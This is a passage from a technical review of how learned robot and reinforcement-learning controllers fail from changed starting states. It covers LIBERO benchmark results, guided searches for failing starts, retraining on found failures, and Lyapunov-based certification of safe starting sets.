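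RIPT-VLA adds reinforcement learning to imitation learning, but it does no better than OpenVLA-OFT from changed starting poses. As with the simulated walkers, more training from the usual starts does not necessarily help a policy succeed from other ones.

In practice, several things tend to change together. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, running 2,000 trials for each pair. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. They measure the interaction by a covariance, which has the same sign as

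s₁₁ · s₀₀ − s₁₀ · s₀₁.

The interaction is zero when each change removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present. In that case, the table's rates for arm pose and lighting would give a success rate of 37.2 × 85.8 / 97.1, or about 33%, with both changes. Fei and colleagues found a consistently negative interaction, so pairs of changes reduced success more than this calculation predicts. A robot moved to another workplace will probably do worse than separate tests of its pose, camera and lighting suggest.

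### Training on changed scenes, and newer models

Fei and colleagues then built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, which they filtered and rebalanced, so its scores differ somewhat from those above. They also trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful trajectories they had collected in varied scenes. The table compares the resulting model's success rates, in percent, with those of models that had no such training.

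| Controller | Trained on altered scenes? | Standard LIBERO | Changed arm pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | No | 97.6 | 21.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, further training | Yes | – | 30.3 |
| UniVLA | No | 95.2 | 46.2 |
| ABot-M0, October 2026 | No | 96.75 | 60.77 |
| Reasoning model, November 2026 | No | 74.4 | 37.9 |

The further training raised the success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the arm's starting pose was changed. The ordinary version of OpenVLA-OFT, trained without any altered data, scored 31.9% from those poses, so the new trajectories may have contributed little to even this small gain.

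One likely reason for the difference is that moving the camera doesn't change the correct movement, so the model only has to learn to take the same actions from different images, whereas a new starting pose requires new actions. The choice of data may also matter, because the set contains only successful trajectories and would therefore lack any pose from which data collection always failed. The result is stronger evidence against training from a wider range of starting poses if many of the 20,000 trajectories began from unusual ones.

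The two newest controllers had no training on altered scenes. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ABot-M0, a VLA with an additional network that extracts three-dimensional geometry from the images. It succeeded from 942 of 1,550 changed arm poses (the 60.77% in the table), the best result of the five controllers but 36 points below its standard score.

ABot-M0's successes show that at least 61% of these starts are solvable. The OpenVLA-OFT model with further training therefore fails from at least 30% of all the changed poses even though another policy can succeed there. The other 39% may include unsolvable starts.

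It isn't clear why ABot-M0 does better. It may be because of the geometry network, or because the saved training script switches off the input that reports the arm's own state, which would prevent the policy from tying its movements to particular joint angles. Ma and colleagues caution that the setting's effect still needs checking against the code. They trained this version only once and ran each altered task once, so the score gives little indication of how much results would vary between training runs.

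Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, built their reasoning model from Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's state, reasons in text, and outputs a new position and orientation for the hand. Ordinary control software then calculates the joint angles and moves the arm there before the next round. Reinforcement learning in simulation, with no demonstrations, raised the model's success rate on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%.

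The reasoning model lost 36.5 points when arm poses changed, almost the same as ABot-M0. Because its standard success rate was lower, it kept only about half of that rate, while ABot-M0 kept 63%. Across all altered tasks, the reasoning model lost only 12.2 points. Changed arm poses make up about 15% of those tasks, so the overall score mostly reflects less harmful changes.

### Do these models replay memorized motions?

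The object-layout column in the first table combines two changes that had very different effects. When Fei and colleagues added distracting objects, several models did almost as well as before, but success rates dropped significantly when the target was moved. They conclude that the models have learned where the target usually is rather than what it is.

Changing the instruction gave similar results. One experiment replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" without changing the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite as it had with the original instructions.

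In 2025, Zhou and colleagues released LIBERO-PRO, another extension of the benchmark. It includes a more drastic test, in which two objects swap positions but the instruction stays the same. Tang and colleagues compare their own results on this test with those Zhou and colleagues reported for a version of π0.5 trained on LIBERO demonstrations. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
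|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| Objects swapped | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| Different task in a familiar scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| Objects restyled | 96.0 | 60.2 |

π0.5 keeps nearly all its success when the demonstrated movement is still correct and loses most of it when the movement has to change. (Its standard score comes from a separate evaluation, but a drop of 76 points is far too large for that to matter.)

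Two results count against the simplest explanation, that the model repeats a fixed motion whatever the cameras show. When Fei and colleagues replaced all camera images with black frames, success fell to nearly zero, although a fixed motion would have worked just as well without images. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, a π0.5 policy trained on 50 demonstrations put two tins in a basket 94.7% of the time after the researchers had moved the tins by up to 5 centimetres. A hand aiming for the old positions would have missed each tin by an average of 3.3 centimetres, which is probably too much for a reliable grasp, so this policy must have adjusted its movements to some extent.

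A less extreme explanation fits both kinds of evidence. In the demonstrations for a task, the soup is always in roughly the same place, so "take the soup" and "take the object on the left" lead to the same actions, just as "go to the goal" and "go down and to the right" did in the square that Peng and colleagues used. A policy that has learned to take the object on the left can follow a soup tin that moves a few centimetres, but it takes the wrong object if the tin swaps places with another object.

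A third possibility is that the policy identifies the right object after a swap but was never trained to reach it there. Success rates can't separate this from the second explanation, but recordings could. A hand that goes to the wrong object indicates selection by position, while one that goes to the right object but fumbles the grasp indicates a lack of training on that arrangement. The instruction tests favour selection by position or by scene, since those models continued the old task even though the new target was visible.

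Tang and colleagues' model lost only 17 points after the swap. They suggest that the contrast between the two models may arise because one imitates and the other reasons. But the models also differ in size, in how they control the arm, and in whether they learned from demonstrations or from trial and error, and any of these differences could contribute.

Tang and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in the standard test, and success fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when the model reasoned briefly. The model therefore needs long reasoning to do well even in the standard test. To find out whether reasoning also protects against swapped objects, one could run the swap test at both reasoning lengths and compare the share of standard successes kept at each length.

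The reasoning explanation also does not easily explain the arm-pose result. If the model works out each movement afresh, an unusual starting pose should reduce its performance less than a rearranged table does, but the drop is about twice as large. Limits on episode length may be part of the reason. Even in the standard test, 33% of the model's Long episodes and 19% of its Goal episodes ended because it ran out of room for text. An arm that starts in an awkward pose may need several more rounds to get back to a useful one.

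### One demonstration against fifty

How far an object can be moved before a policy fails depends partly on how the policy learned the task. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (August 2026) compares training on 50 demonstrations of a task with training on a single demonstration followed by reinforcement learning.

The second method, MIDAS, first trains π0.5 to imitate the demonstration. It then freezes that model and adds a small network, which receives the model's proposed movement and outputs the movement the arm makes. The small network learns by trial and error, rewarded only for finishing the task. Early successes are rare, so the algorithm stores them separately and replays them more often. From the standard starts, this training raised average success on the ten Long tasks from 33.5% to 91.2%.

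The researchers then moved the objects in three of these tasks. They placed each object at a random point within a circle around its usual position, so the distances given are maximums. They also rotated the objects by up to 0.1, 0.15 or 0.25 radians. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Task and training | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm | Up to 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
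| Two tins in basket, MIDAS | 52.7 | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| Two tins in basket, 50 demonstrations | 94.7 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
| Two moka pots on stove, MIDAS | 49.3 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| Two moka pots on stove, 50 demonstrations | 84.0 | 76.0 | 25.3 |
| Bowl in drawer, MIDAS | 88.7 | 70.0 | 37.3 |
| Bowl in drawer, 50 demonstrations | 59.3 | 45.3 | 23.3 |

From the standard starts, MIDAS scored 82.7% with the tins, 76.0% with the pots and 98.7% with the bowl. With the tins, the policy trained on 50 demonstrations did better from moved starts than MIDAS did from standard ones, so it may simply be the better policy for that task. A more informative comparison is how much of its success each policy kept when the shift grew from 5 to 10 centimetres, which was 27% for MIDAS and 73% for the other policy.

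The researchers attribute this to state coverage. Fifty demonstrations show the arm reaching for objects in many slightly different places. MIDAS trains around one demonstrated path, so its training data covers only a narrow tube of states. Trial and error makes the policy reliable inside the tube, but a tin 10 centimetres away can put the arm outside it, where the policy has little training.

This explanation fits the bowl task less well, because MIDAS did better there at every distance. Demonstration coverage evidently isn't enough, because a policy also has to grasp reliably in the places it has covered. Practice may matter more for that than further demonstrations. The bowl task also has fewer combinations to cover, because it involves moving one object rather than two.

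The number of objects affects how to read the distances as well. A point drawn evenly from a 10-centimetre circle falls within 5 centimetres of the centre a quarter of the time. If MIDAS succeeds with the bowl in 88.7% of those cases, its success rate between 5 and 10 centimetres must be

(70.0 − 0.25 × 88.7) / 0.75 ≈ 64%,

ignoring the slightly larger rotation. With two objects, both fall within 5 centimetres only one time in sixteen, so nearly every start in the wider test goes beyond the narrower one. The same label of "10 centimetres" therefore means a larger shift for the tins and the pots than for the bowl.

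### Widening the range of object positions

The researchers also tried to widen MIDAS's coverage without more demonstrations. They continued its training with the objects moved by up to 5 centimetres, then 10, then 20, going to the next distance whenever its success rate passed 60%. They did this for the tins and the pots but not the bowl, because the bowl policy had already passed the threshold at 10 centimetres.

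At 5 centimetres, the curriculum raised success from 52.7% to 68.7% with the tins and from 49.3% to 70.0% with the pots. At 10 centimetres, it brought the pots policy almost level with 50 demonstrations but left the tins policy far behind and well short of the threshold for moving on. Because training now includes these displacements, the results measure how well the policy learns a wider range of starts, not how it handles extreme ones.

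The curriculum divides a large displacement into a series of small ones, because a policy that can handle one step has a fair chance of some success at the next. Some changes are harder to divide, such as swapping two objects. When the researchers did this, the success rate of the MIDAS policy without the curriculum fell from an average of 88.7% to zero on all five tasks tested. Restyling the objects in the same tasks lowered it only to 82.0%, and rewording the instruction made almost no difference.

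Changing an object's shape had mixed effects. MIDAS still succeeded 90.7% of the time with a differently shaped bowl, but its success rate fell from 89.3% to 20.7% with a different mug and to below 3% with differently shaped food containers. The researchers attribute the difference to whether the old grasp still works. That is plausible, but it's easier to say that an object needs a new grasp after the policy has failed than before. Measuring in advance which objects the old grasp can hold would turn this explanation into a prediction that can be tested.

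If a start needs a new kind of movement, more practice from nearby starts may never produce a first success to learn from. The researchers leave open whether each distinct way of doing a task needs its own demonstration. Giving the robot one demonstration of the swapped arrangement, followed by the same reinforcement learning, would test this directly.

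## Searching for the starting states that make a policy fail

The robot arms failed so often from changed starts that any reasonable test would have exposed the problem. A policy that fails from only one start in 10,000 is harder to catch, because a few thousand random episodes will probably include no failures.

### How many random trials a rare failure takes

If a policy fails from one start in 10,000, a random trial succeeds with probability 0.9999, and n independent trials all succeed with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs 0.9999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so

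n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

For any small failure rate p, the answer is about 3/p.

Running an episode usually costs far more than drawing a starting state. A tester can therefore draw many candidate starts, rank them by how likely the policy is to fail, and run only the top one. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 candidates for each trial and ranks them perfectly. The trial then ends in failure whenever at least one candidate is a failing start, which has probability

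1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0952.

The first failure takes an average of 1/0.0952, or about 10.5, trials, compared with 10,000 for random testing. Running 30 trials gives a 95% chance of at least one failure. The ranking reduces the number of episodes the tester has to run, but not the number of candidates drawn, which still averages about 10,500.

Ranking n candidates can make the search at most n times faster, even if chance affects the outcome of an episode. This is because the top candidate's failure probability is at most the sum of all the candidates' failure probabilities, and that sum averages n · p, where p is the average failure probability of a candidate.

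### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The difficulty is getting a good ranking of the starting states. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a failure predictor, a model that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting state.

They trained the predictor on episodes recorded while the agent was still learning, when it failed much more often than it did after training. Episodes of the finished agent contain too few failures. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid, failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 episodes would include only about three failures. Each record contains the starting state, the outcome, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore. They left out the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed very frequently. The predictor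 needed no new episodes because these had already been generated in training the agent.

Uesato and colleagues search for a failure by drawing n starting states at random, running the one with the highest predicted failure probability, and repeating with fresh draws until the agent fails. Drawing new candidates each time protects against a predictor that is badly wrong about one start.

They tested this on two tasks, with five agents for each. In Driving, the starting state is the shape of a race track in the TORCS simulator, described by 12 numbers, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In Humanoid, the starting state is a standing pose, and the agent fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. They set n to 1,000 for Driving and 10,000 for Humanoid. The table gives the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median over the five agents with the range in brackets.

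| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
| Speed-up | 198 (65–250) | 3,100 (2,100–3,800) |

At the median failure rates, even a perfect ranking would need about 1.6 episodes on average for Driving and 11.5 for Humanoid. The predictor takes roughly three times as many in both tasks, so its ranking is rather good. With ten times as many candidates per trial, the medians fell further, to 3 episodes for Driving and 11 for Humanoid.

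For Humanoid, random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a failure. Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and the search then took 6 minutes. Training the humanoid took slightly fewer than 300,000 episodes, but random testing needs about 330,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A designer who ran as many test episodes as training episodes could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent never falls.

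### If strong agents fail in different places

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail from related starts. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with an idealized case in which the failure probability of version θ from start x is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where g measures how difficult the start is and h how fragile the version is. If a weak version fails 100 times as often as the finished one, it provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the finished agent, but that multiplies every start's score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

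Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, and the assumption can fail altogether. Suppose the weak versions of a humanoid agent fall from crouched poses, while the finished agent handles every crouch but falls from poses that lean backwards. The candidate judged most likely to fail, out of 10,000, will nearly always be a crouch, so the search could take longer than random testing or never find a failure.

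One of the comparison methods ran into a mild version of this problem. It reran the starts that had caused failures during training, beginning with the most recent. On Humanoid it took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing needed. For one of the five agents, though, none of the old starts caused a failure any more, and Uesato and colleagues had to fall back on random testing. That agent had learned to handle the poses it had failed from but could still fail from similar ones.

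The humanoid predictor has some protection against missing unfamiliar failures. It compares a start with the 32 most similar ones on record and returns the weighted share that failed. If none of them is very similar, the estimate moves towards one half, which ranks the start as highly suspect. A tester can also run random testing alongside the guided search, which takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone.

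### From a failing start to a failure rate

One failing start shows that a policy can fail, but not how often it does. The failure rate among the most suspect starts is higher than the policy's overall failure rate. A tester can correct for this with importance sampling, which gives less weight to failures from starts that the test oversampled.

Uesato and colleagues draw a random start x and run an episode from it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the predictor's estimate of the probability of failure. Otherwise, they draw again. They weight each failure by Z / √f(x), where Z is the average of √f over random starts. They can calculate Z from the predictor without running any episodes.

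Suppose 1% of starts are risky and end in failure one time in 100, while all other starts are safe. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000. Suppose also that the predictor is right about the risky starts but gives the safe ones a failure probability of one in 10,000. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.01, so

Z = 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0109.

Risky starts now make up 9.2% of the episodes instead of 1%, and 100,000 episodes contain about 92 failures instead of 10. Each failure counts as 0.0109 / 0.1 = 0.109, so the estimate still averages one in 10,000, but it varies less because it is based on nine times as many failures.

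To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, this method needed 750 episodes for Driving, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For Humanoid, it needed 15,000, compared with 510,000. These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because estimating the rate accurately requires covering every kind of failing start.

Estimates like these can help a designer choose which version of a policy to deploy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The guided estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would select. Taking the last version would have been a poor choice, because reliability rose and fell during training.

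Even if the predictor is wrong about where the failures are, the estimate is correct on average, as long as the predictor gives every failing start a probability above zero. But in a limited test, the estimate can be far off. Suppose the predictor in the example had given the safe starts a probability of one in 100 million, and one of them failed. That failure would count as 11, a thousand times as much as a failure from a risky start. Most tests would miss it and report too low a rate, and the few that caught it would report a rate far too high.

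Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, limit this problem by drawing a share α of the starts from a region where they suspect failures and the rest from the original distribution. No failure can then count as more than 1/(1 − α) failures, or 1.18 when α = 0.15.

They tested it on a car that has to brake behind another. They began with a set of starting distances and speeds that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that brakes at only 3. About 0.85% of the starts led to a collision, and these lay in a small region near the edge of the set. The guided test's upper bound on the failure rate approached the true value much faster than the bound from random testing. On a quadcopter the benefit was small. After a million trials, the guided bound was 0.0138 and the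 random bound was 0.0143, against a true rate of about 0.0137. The suspected region had missed some of the quadcopter's failing starts.

### Searching outside the training range

The humanoid's training and test poses came from the same distribution, so all the failing starts found for it were rare rather than extreme. Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept the search within the training distribution. Their driving task fits this description less well, because the agent trained on tracks with sharper bends than the test tracks, and fewer than 20 of its training tracks could have come from the test distribution.

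A search within the training range cannot find an extreme start. In the parking benchmark, even a perfect search over gaps of 12 to 13.5 metres would miss the network's failures in tighter gaps. To find those, a tester has to search a wider set of starts. But the tester usually doesn't know how often each of those starts would come up in use, so the search can find where the policy fails but can't give a meaningful failure rate.

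Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, searched a set of this kind in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two characters put onions in a pot, fill dishes with soup and deliver them. One network controlled both characters. Every training game began with empty counters and pots. Wang and Liu made at most three changes to each test game, all before it began. Each change put an onion or a dish on a counter, or put some onions in a pot.

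To find damaging changes, they recorded games from the normal start and noted the agent's preferred action at each step. They used the network's gradient to estimate how much each change would lower the probability of that action, then summed each change's estimates over all the recorded steps. They discarded changes that had often come up in the recorded games and combined the remaining changes that had the largest totals. The search itself requires no new games, but it does require access to the network's internals.

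A self-play agent, trained with copies of itself, scored an average of 374 across the study's six kitchens from the normal start. Three random changes to the starting state reduced this to 46, and three changes chosen by the search reduced it to 18. Changes chosen for one agent also harmed other agents more than random changes did, but less than changes chosen for those agents. Wang and Liu say the added objects seldom got in the way of what the agent had been doing. It could therefore presumably have scored well in many of these games by cooking as usual.

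When the policy controls a robot arm, there are many more possibilities to search. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches over 25 numbers that describe the positions of the objects, the camera and the light, and the colours of the table and reflections. Of these, only changes to the object positions require the arm to move differently.

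Their method, Q-DEG, tests eight scenes at a time. If a scene contradicts the instruction, for example because the "bowl next to the plate" is far from the plate, the algorithm moves the objects by the smallest amount that makes the scene match the instruction. The policy then attempts the task four times in each scene, and the scene's score is the share of attempts that fail. The algorithm shifts its next draws towards high-scoring scenes.

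A search for high scores alone tends to return many versions of the same failure. Q-DEG therefore sorts scenes into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, based on the policy's internal activity at its first observation of the scene. It rewards a scene only for the amount by which its score exceeds its cell's threshold. Each threshold starts at zero and rises by a tenth of the difference whenever a scene exceeds it. A scene with three failures in four attempts gets a reward of 0.75 in an empty cell, and a second such scene in the same cell gets 0.675. This falling reward pushes the search towards new kinds of failure.

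In tests on the Spatial suite of LIBERO, all the search methods found hundreds of scenes in which the policies sometimes failed. Q-DEG found the most varied set, and it also found the most such scenes for π0.5, the policy whose failures were hardest to find.

### Who chooses the wider set, and what is solvable in it

Zhao and colleagues reran the original π0.5 policy on failures found by three searches. It succeeded 77% of the time on failures from random changes, 55% on those from a search for high failure rates alone, and 38% on those from Q-DEG. Because the success rate depends on the search as well as the policy, a claim that a robot "fails in 62% of adversarial scenes" means little unless the tester also says which scenes were allowed and how the search chose among them.

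The limits also affect whether a search finds anything useful. When Zhao and colleagues drew scenes evenly from the full valid range, the policies usually failed all four attempts. Out of 800 scenes, π0.5 had both successes and failures in 179, OpenVLA-OFT in 29 and π0-FAST in none. The scenes where every attempt failed may have been unsolvable, or too far from anything the policy had learned.

A tester may also adjust the limits after seeing some results. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), which tests a library of learned robot skills, reports doing this. After seeing results on a harder set of out-of-range starts, its researchers halved how far the starts lay outside the range and drew new ones. Every method faced the same new starts, so comparisons between methods are still reasonable. The absolute success rates are less informative, because the researchers chose the difficulty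 partly in response to earlier results.

A search that rewards failure will also strongly favor unsolvable starts. Uesato and colleagues avoided most of them by taking the humanoid's starting poses from the middle of episodes in which a separately trained agent stayed upright. Wang and Liu allowed only changes that the characters could have made during a normal game. The changed kitchen is therefore reachable, though this doesn't strictly guarantee that the agent can still score well from there.

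Another option is to have a different controller attempt the start. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* used a scripted planner, but both the planner and the learned skills failed on two drawer layouts. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based driver's behaviour to steer its scenario generator towards dangerous but solvable traffic. The scenarios vary how other vehicles move throughout the episode, so the shift isn't limited to the starting state, but the paper's reason for excluding unsolvable cases applies to starts too. If every action ends in the same large penalty, the policy can't learn which action is better, and it may learn to drive far too cautiously.

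Q-DEG tests whether a scene is solvable by running the policy itself, and gives the scene a score of zero if all four attempts fail. But four failures are weak evidence that a scene is unsolvable. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time in a scene has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, so the rule steers the search away from many of the solvable scenes where the policy does worst.

Physics can sometimes show whether a failure was avoidable, although the answer depends on when the calculation begins. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck planner by adding errors to its estimate of another vehicle's position throughout each episode, rather than by changing the start. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 episodes. One guided search caused nine collisions in 300 episodes,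 and another caused collisions in 94.6% of 300, but with much less likely errors. Warner and colleagues classified four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which the truck cannot do. On average, though, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Braking earlier might have prevented some of these collisions, so they don't show that the episodes were unsolvable from the start.

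### Whether training on the failures repairs the policy

Once a search has found failing starts, the natural next step is to train on them. Reinforcement learning alone may achieve little if the agent never earns a reward from those starts. Wang and Liu's defence, BAT, therefore has two stages. The first uses supervised learning to make the agent act in changed kitchens roughly as it would in the normal one. Its targets are softened action probabilities, so the agent doesn't simply learn to ignore every change. The second stage uses reinforcement learning from a mixture of the normal start, five starts found by the search and five random ones.

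The table compares BAT with other kinds of training, again averaging the published scores over the six kitchens. FCP agents had originally trained with a varied group of partners. RADIAL is an existing defence against small changes in an agent's observations.

| Agent | Normal start | Random changes | Searched changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| FCP, extra training | 393 | 76 | 32 |
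| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts in training | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Self-play with BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |
| FCP with BAT | 454 | 293 | 194 |

Agents given more training from the normal start still failed almost completely in changed kitchens, so the improvement comes from the new starts, not the extra training. Ordinary training on the same mixture of starts provides much of the benefit. Against searched changes, it did better than self-play with BAT in two of the six kitchens. BAT is the only defence here that also raised scores from the normal start.

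BAT training made failures less severe, but changes found by search still did more damage than random ones. After training, they reduced the self-play agent's score by 61%, compared with 40% for random changes.

Zhao and colleagues trained their policies on successes instead. For each difficult scene, they kept the shortest successful attempt and trained the policy to imitate it, along with a tenth of the original demonstrations. They did this separately for the scenes from each search and held back 20% of the scenes for testing. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the three policies.

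| Policy and training | Standard tasks | Random search | Failure-only search | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 98.4 | 77.4 | 55.0 | 38.0 |
| π0.5, random search | 85.6 | 78.0 | 49.4 | 61.8 |
| π0.5, failure-only search | 93.6 | 83.3 | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| π0.5, Q-DEG | 95.6 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 81.8 |
| π0-FAST, original | 96.8 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 54.8 |
| π0-FAST, random search | 68.6 | 39.4 | 38.5 | 51.3 |
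| π0-FAST, failure-only search | 82.6 | 37.8 | 24.8 | 36.9 |
| π0-FAST, Q-DEG | 89.6 | 48.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |

Training on the failures from a narrow search can make a policy worse. Trained on scenes from the failure-only search, π0-FAST did worse on held-out scenes from that search and lost 18 points on Q-DEG's scenes and 14 on the standard tasks. Training on Q-DEG's more varied scenes improved all three policies on all three sets of failures, by 1.3 to 43.8 points. But the policies also lost 2.4 to 7.2 points on the standard tasks, so even the best of these repairs introduced some failures where the policy had worked before.

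The comparison between the original π0.5 policy and the retrained policies seems fair, because the original policy's 77.4% success rate must come from new attempts. The search keeps a scene only if the policy fails at least one of four attempts, so the success rate in those attempts could not exceed 75%. New attempts matter because the search will keep some scenes in which the policy was just unlucky, and these look easier when tested again, even without retraining. Reusing the original attempts would therefore have exaggerated the gains from retraining.

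A more serious limitation is that all the test scenes came from searches against the original policies, so they show how many old failures the training fixed but not how many new ones it created elsewhere. Repeating the search against the retrained policy, with the same limits and number of attempts, would help to estimate the number of new failures.

Within a fixed distribution of starts, it is easier to tell whether training removed more failures than it caused, because the overall failure rate includes both old and new failures. For example, training Uesato and colleagues' driving agent on tracks with sharper bends reduced its failure rate on the ordinary test tracks about twentyfold, so the training removed far more failures on those tracks than it caused.

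## Controllers with a certified set of safe starts

A mathematical proof can cover every start in a set at once, unlike a search for failing starts. Researchers can now give such proofs for some learned controllers when the state consists of only a few numbers.

The proofs concern the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which a controlled system settles at its target. If settling there is the whole task, this region is the controller's success set. Nobody can simulate infinitely many starts, so the proofs rely on a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that gives each state a number, much like an amount of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Suppose that from every state x in some set, one step of the controller leads to a state in the same set and satisfies

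V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x),

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A trajectory that starts in the set then never leaves it, and V shrinks towards zero, so the system settles at its target. With κ = 0.01, V is below 1% of its initial value after 500 steps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on these proofs, give the general theorem. The condition concerns one step at a time, so checking it doesn't require simulating any episodes.

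### A certificate for the one-dimensional system

In the one-dimensional system from the background, next x = 2x + u. The policy there brings x to zero in one step if |x| is at most 0.4, and pushes towards zero with a fixed force of 0.8 if |x| is larger. Take V = |x|. For a non-zero start up to 0.4, V drops straight to zero. Beyond 0.4, V goes from |x| to 2|x| − 0.8, so it changes by

(2|x| − 0.8) − |x| = |x| − 0.8.

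This is negative when |x| is below 0.8, zero at 0.8 and positive above it, so V falls for every non-zero start with |x| below 0.8. The distance from |x| to 0.8 also doubles at each step until |x| is at most 0.4, so V can't level off on the way down. This proves that the policy succeeds from every start with |x| below 0.8.

Requiring V to fall at a minimum rate makes the certified set a little smaller. The condition 2|x| − 0.8 ≤ (1 − κ)|x| holds up to |x| = 0.8 / (1 + κ), which is 0.792 for κ = 0.01 and 0.727 for κ = 0.1. The policy still succeeds from starts between 0.727 and 0.8, so it doesn't necessarily fail from starts outside a certified set.

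Starts from 0.8 up to 1 are solvable, but this policy fails from them, so no choice of V can certify it for those starts. A policy that increases its push up to full force changes V by |x| − 1 instead, and the same V certifies it for every solvable start. Enlarging the certified set can therefore require changing the controller, not only V.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

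In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), Yang, Dai and colleagues trained neural controllers together with their Lyapunov functions. Two of their systems were an inverted pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, and a planar quadrotor, a drone that moves only in a vertical plane. The quadrotor's state has six numbers: two for position, one for tilt and three for the corresponding speeds.

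The networks are tiny. The quadrotor's controller has two layers of eight neurons, and the pendulum's has four. Yang and colleagues chose formulas that guarantee some of the required properties whatever the networks learn. The controller always outputs the correct holding action at the target, and V is zero there and positive elsewhere.

They then fixed a box B of states around the target and defined the candidate region as the states in B where V is below a threshold ρ. For every state x in B, at least one of these statements has to be true:

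- V(x) is at least ρ, so x is outside the candidate region.
- V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), and the next state is still in B.

Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box B, even at states outside the region they certified, and then kept only the largest region of the form V < ρ that fitted inside the box. Yang and colleagues compare this with their own method on a two-dimensional system in which every step shrinks the state by 10%. With V equal to the squared distance from the target, the earlier approach certifies a disc inside a square box, while theirs certifies the whole square, which is 27% larger. In six dimensions, the whole box would have about 12 times the volume of the ball inside it.

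Training repeats a loop with three steps:

1. Take points on the edge of B and move them downhill on V to estimate the lowest value of V there. Set ρ to a multiple of this value.
2. Draw states inside B and move each one by gradient steps towards a worse violation of the condition. Add the resulting states to the training data.
3. Adjust the controller and V together to reduce the violations at all the stored states.

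The search in the second step resembles the searches for failing starts, but it needs only one step of the system to evaluate a candidate. A counterexample is a weaker finding than a failing start. It shows only that V doesn't fall fast enough at that state or that the next state is outside the box, so the controller may still succeed from the counterexample.

The training objective also has a term that rewards the networks for including chosen states in the region, since otherwise a uselessly small region could satisfy the condition. Another term penalizes large weights, which keeps the functions from changing steeply and makes them easier to verify. Yang and colleagues also started with a small box and enlarged it during training.

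### How branch-and-bound closes the proof

The gradient search can miss counterexamples, so when it stops finding them, a verifier, α,β-CROWN, still has to prove the condition for every state in B. The verifier takes a box of states and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds. If the bound is positive, every state in the box satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box in two and tries each half. It stops when it has proved the condition for every piece, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

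The bounds come from enclosing each non-linear operation between two straight lines. A ReLU neuron, for example, outputs its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise. If x ranges from −1 to 3, the line 0.75 · (x + 1) is never below the output, but at x = 0 it is 0.75 too high. Splitting the range at zero removes this error because the neuron is linear on each side. This is why smaller boxes give tighter bounds.

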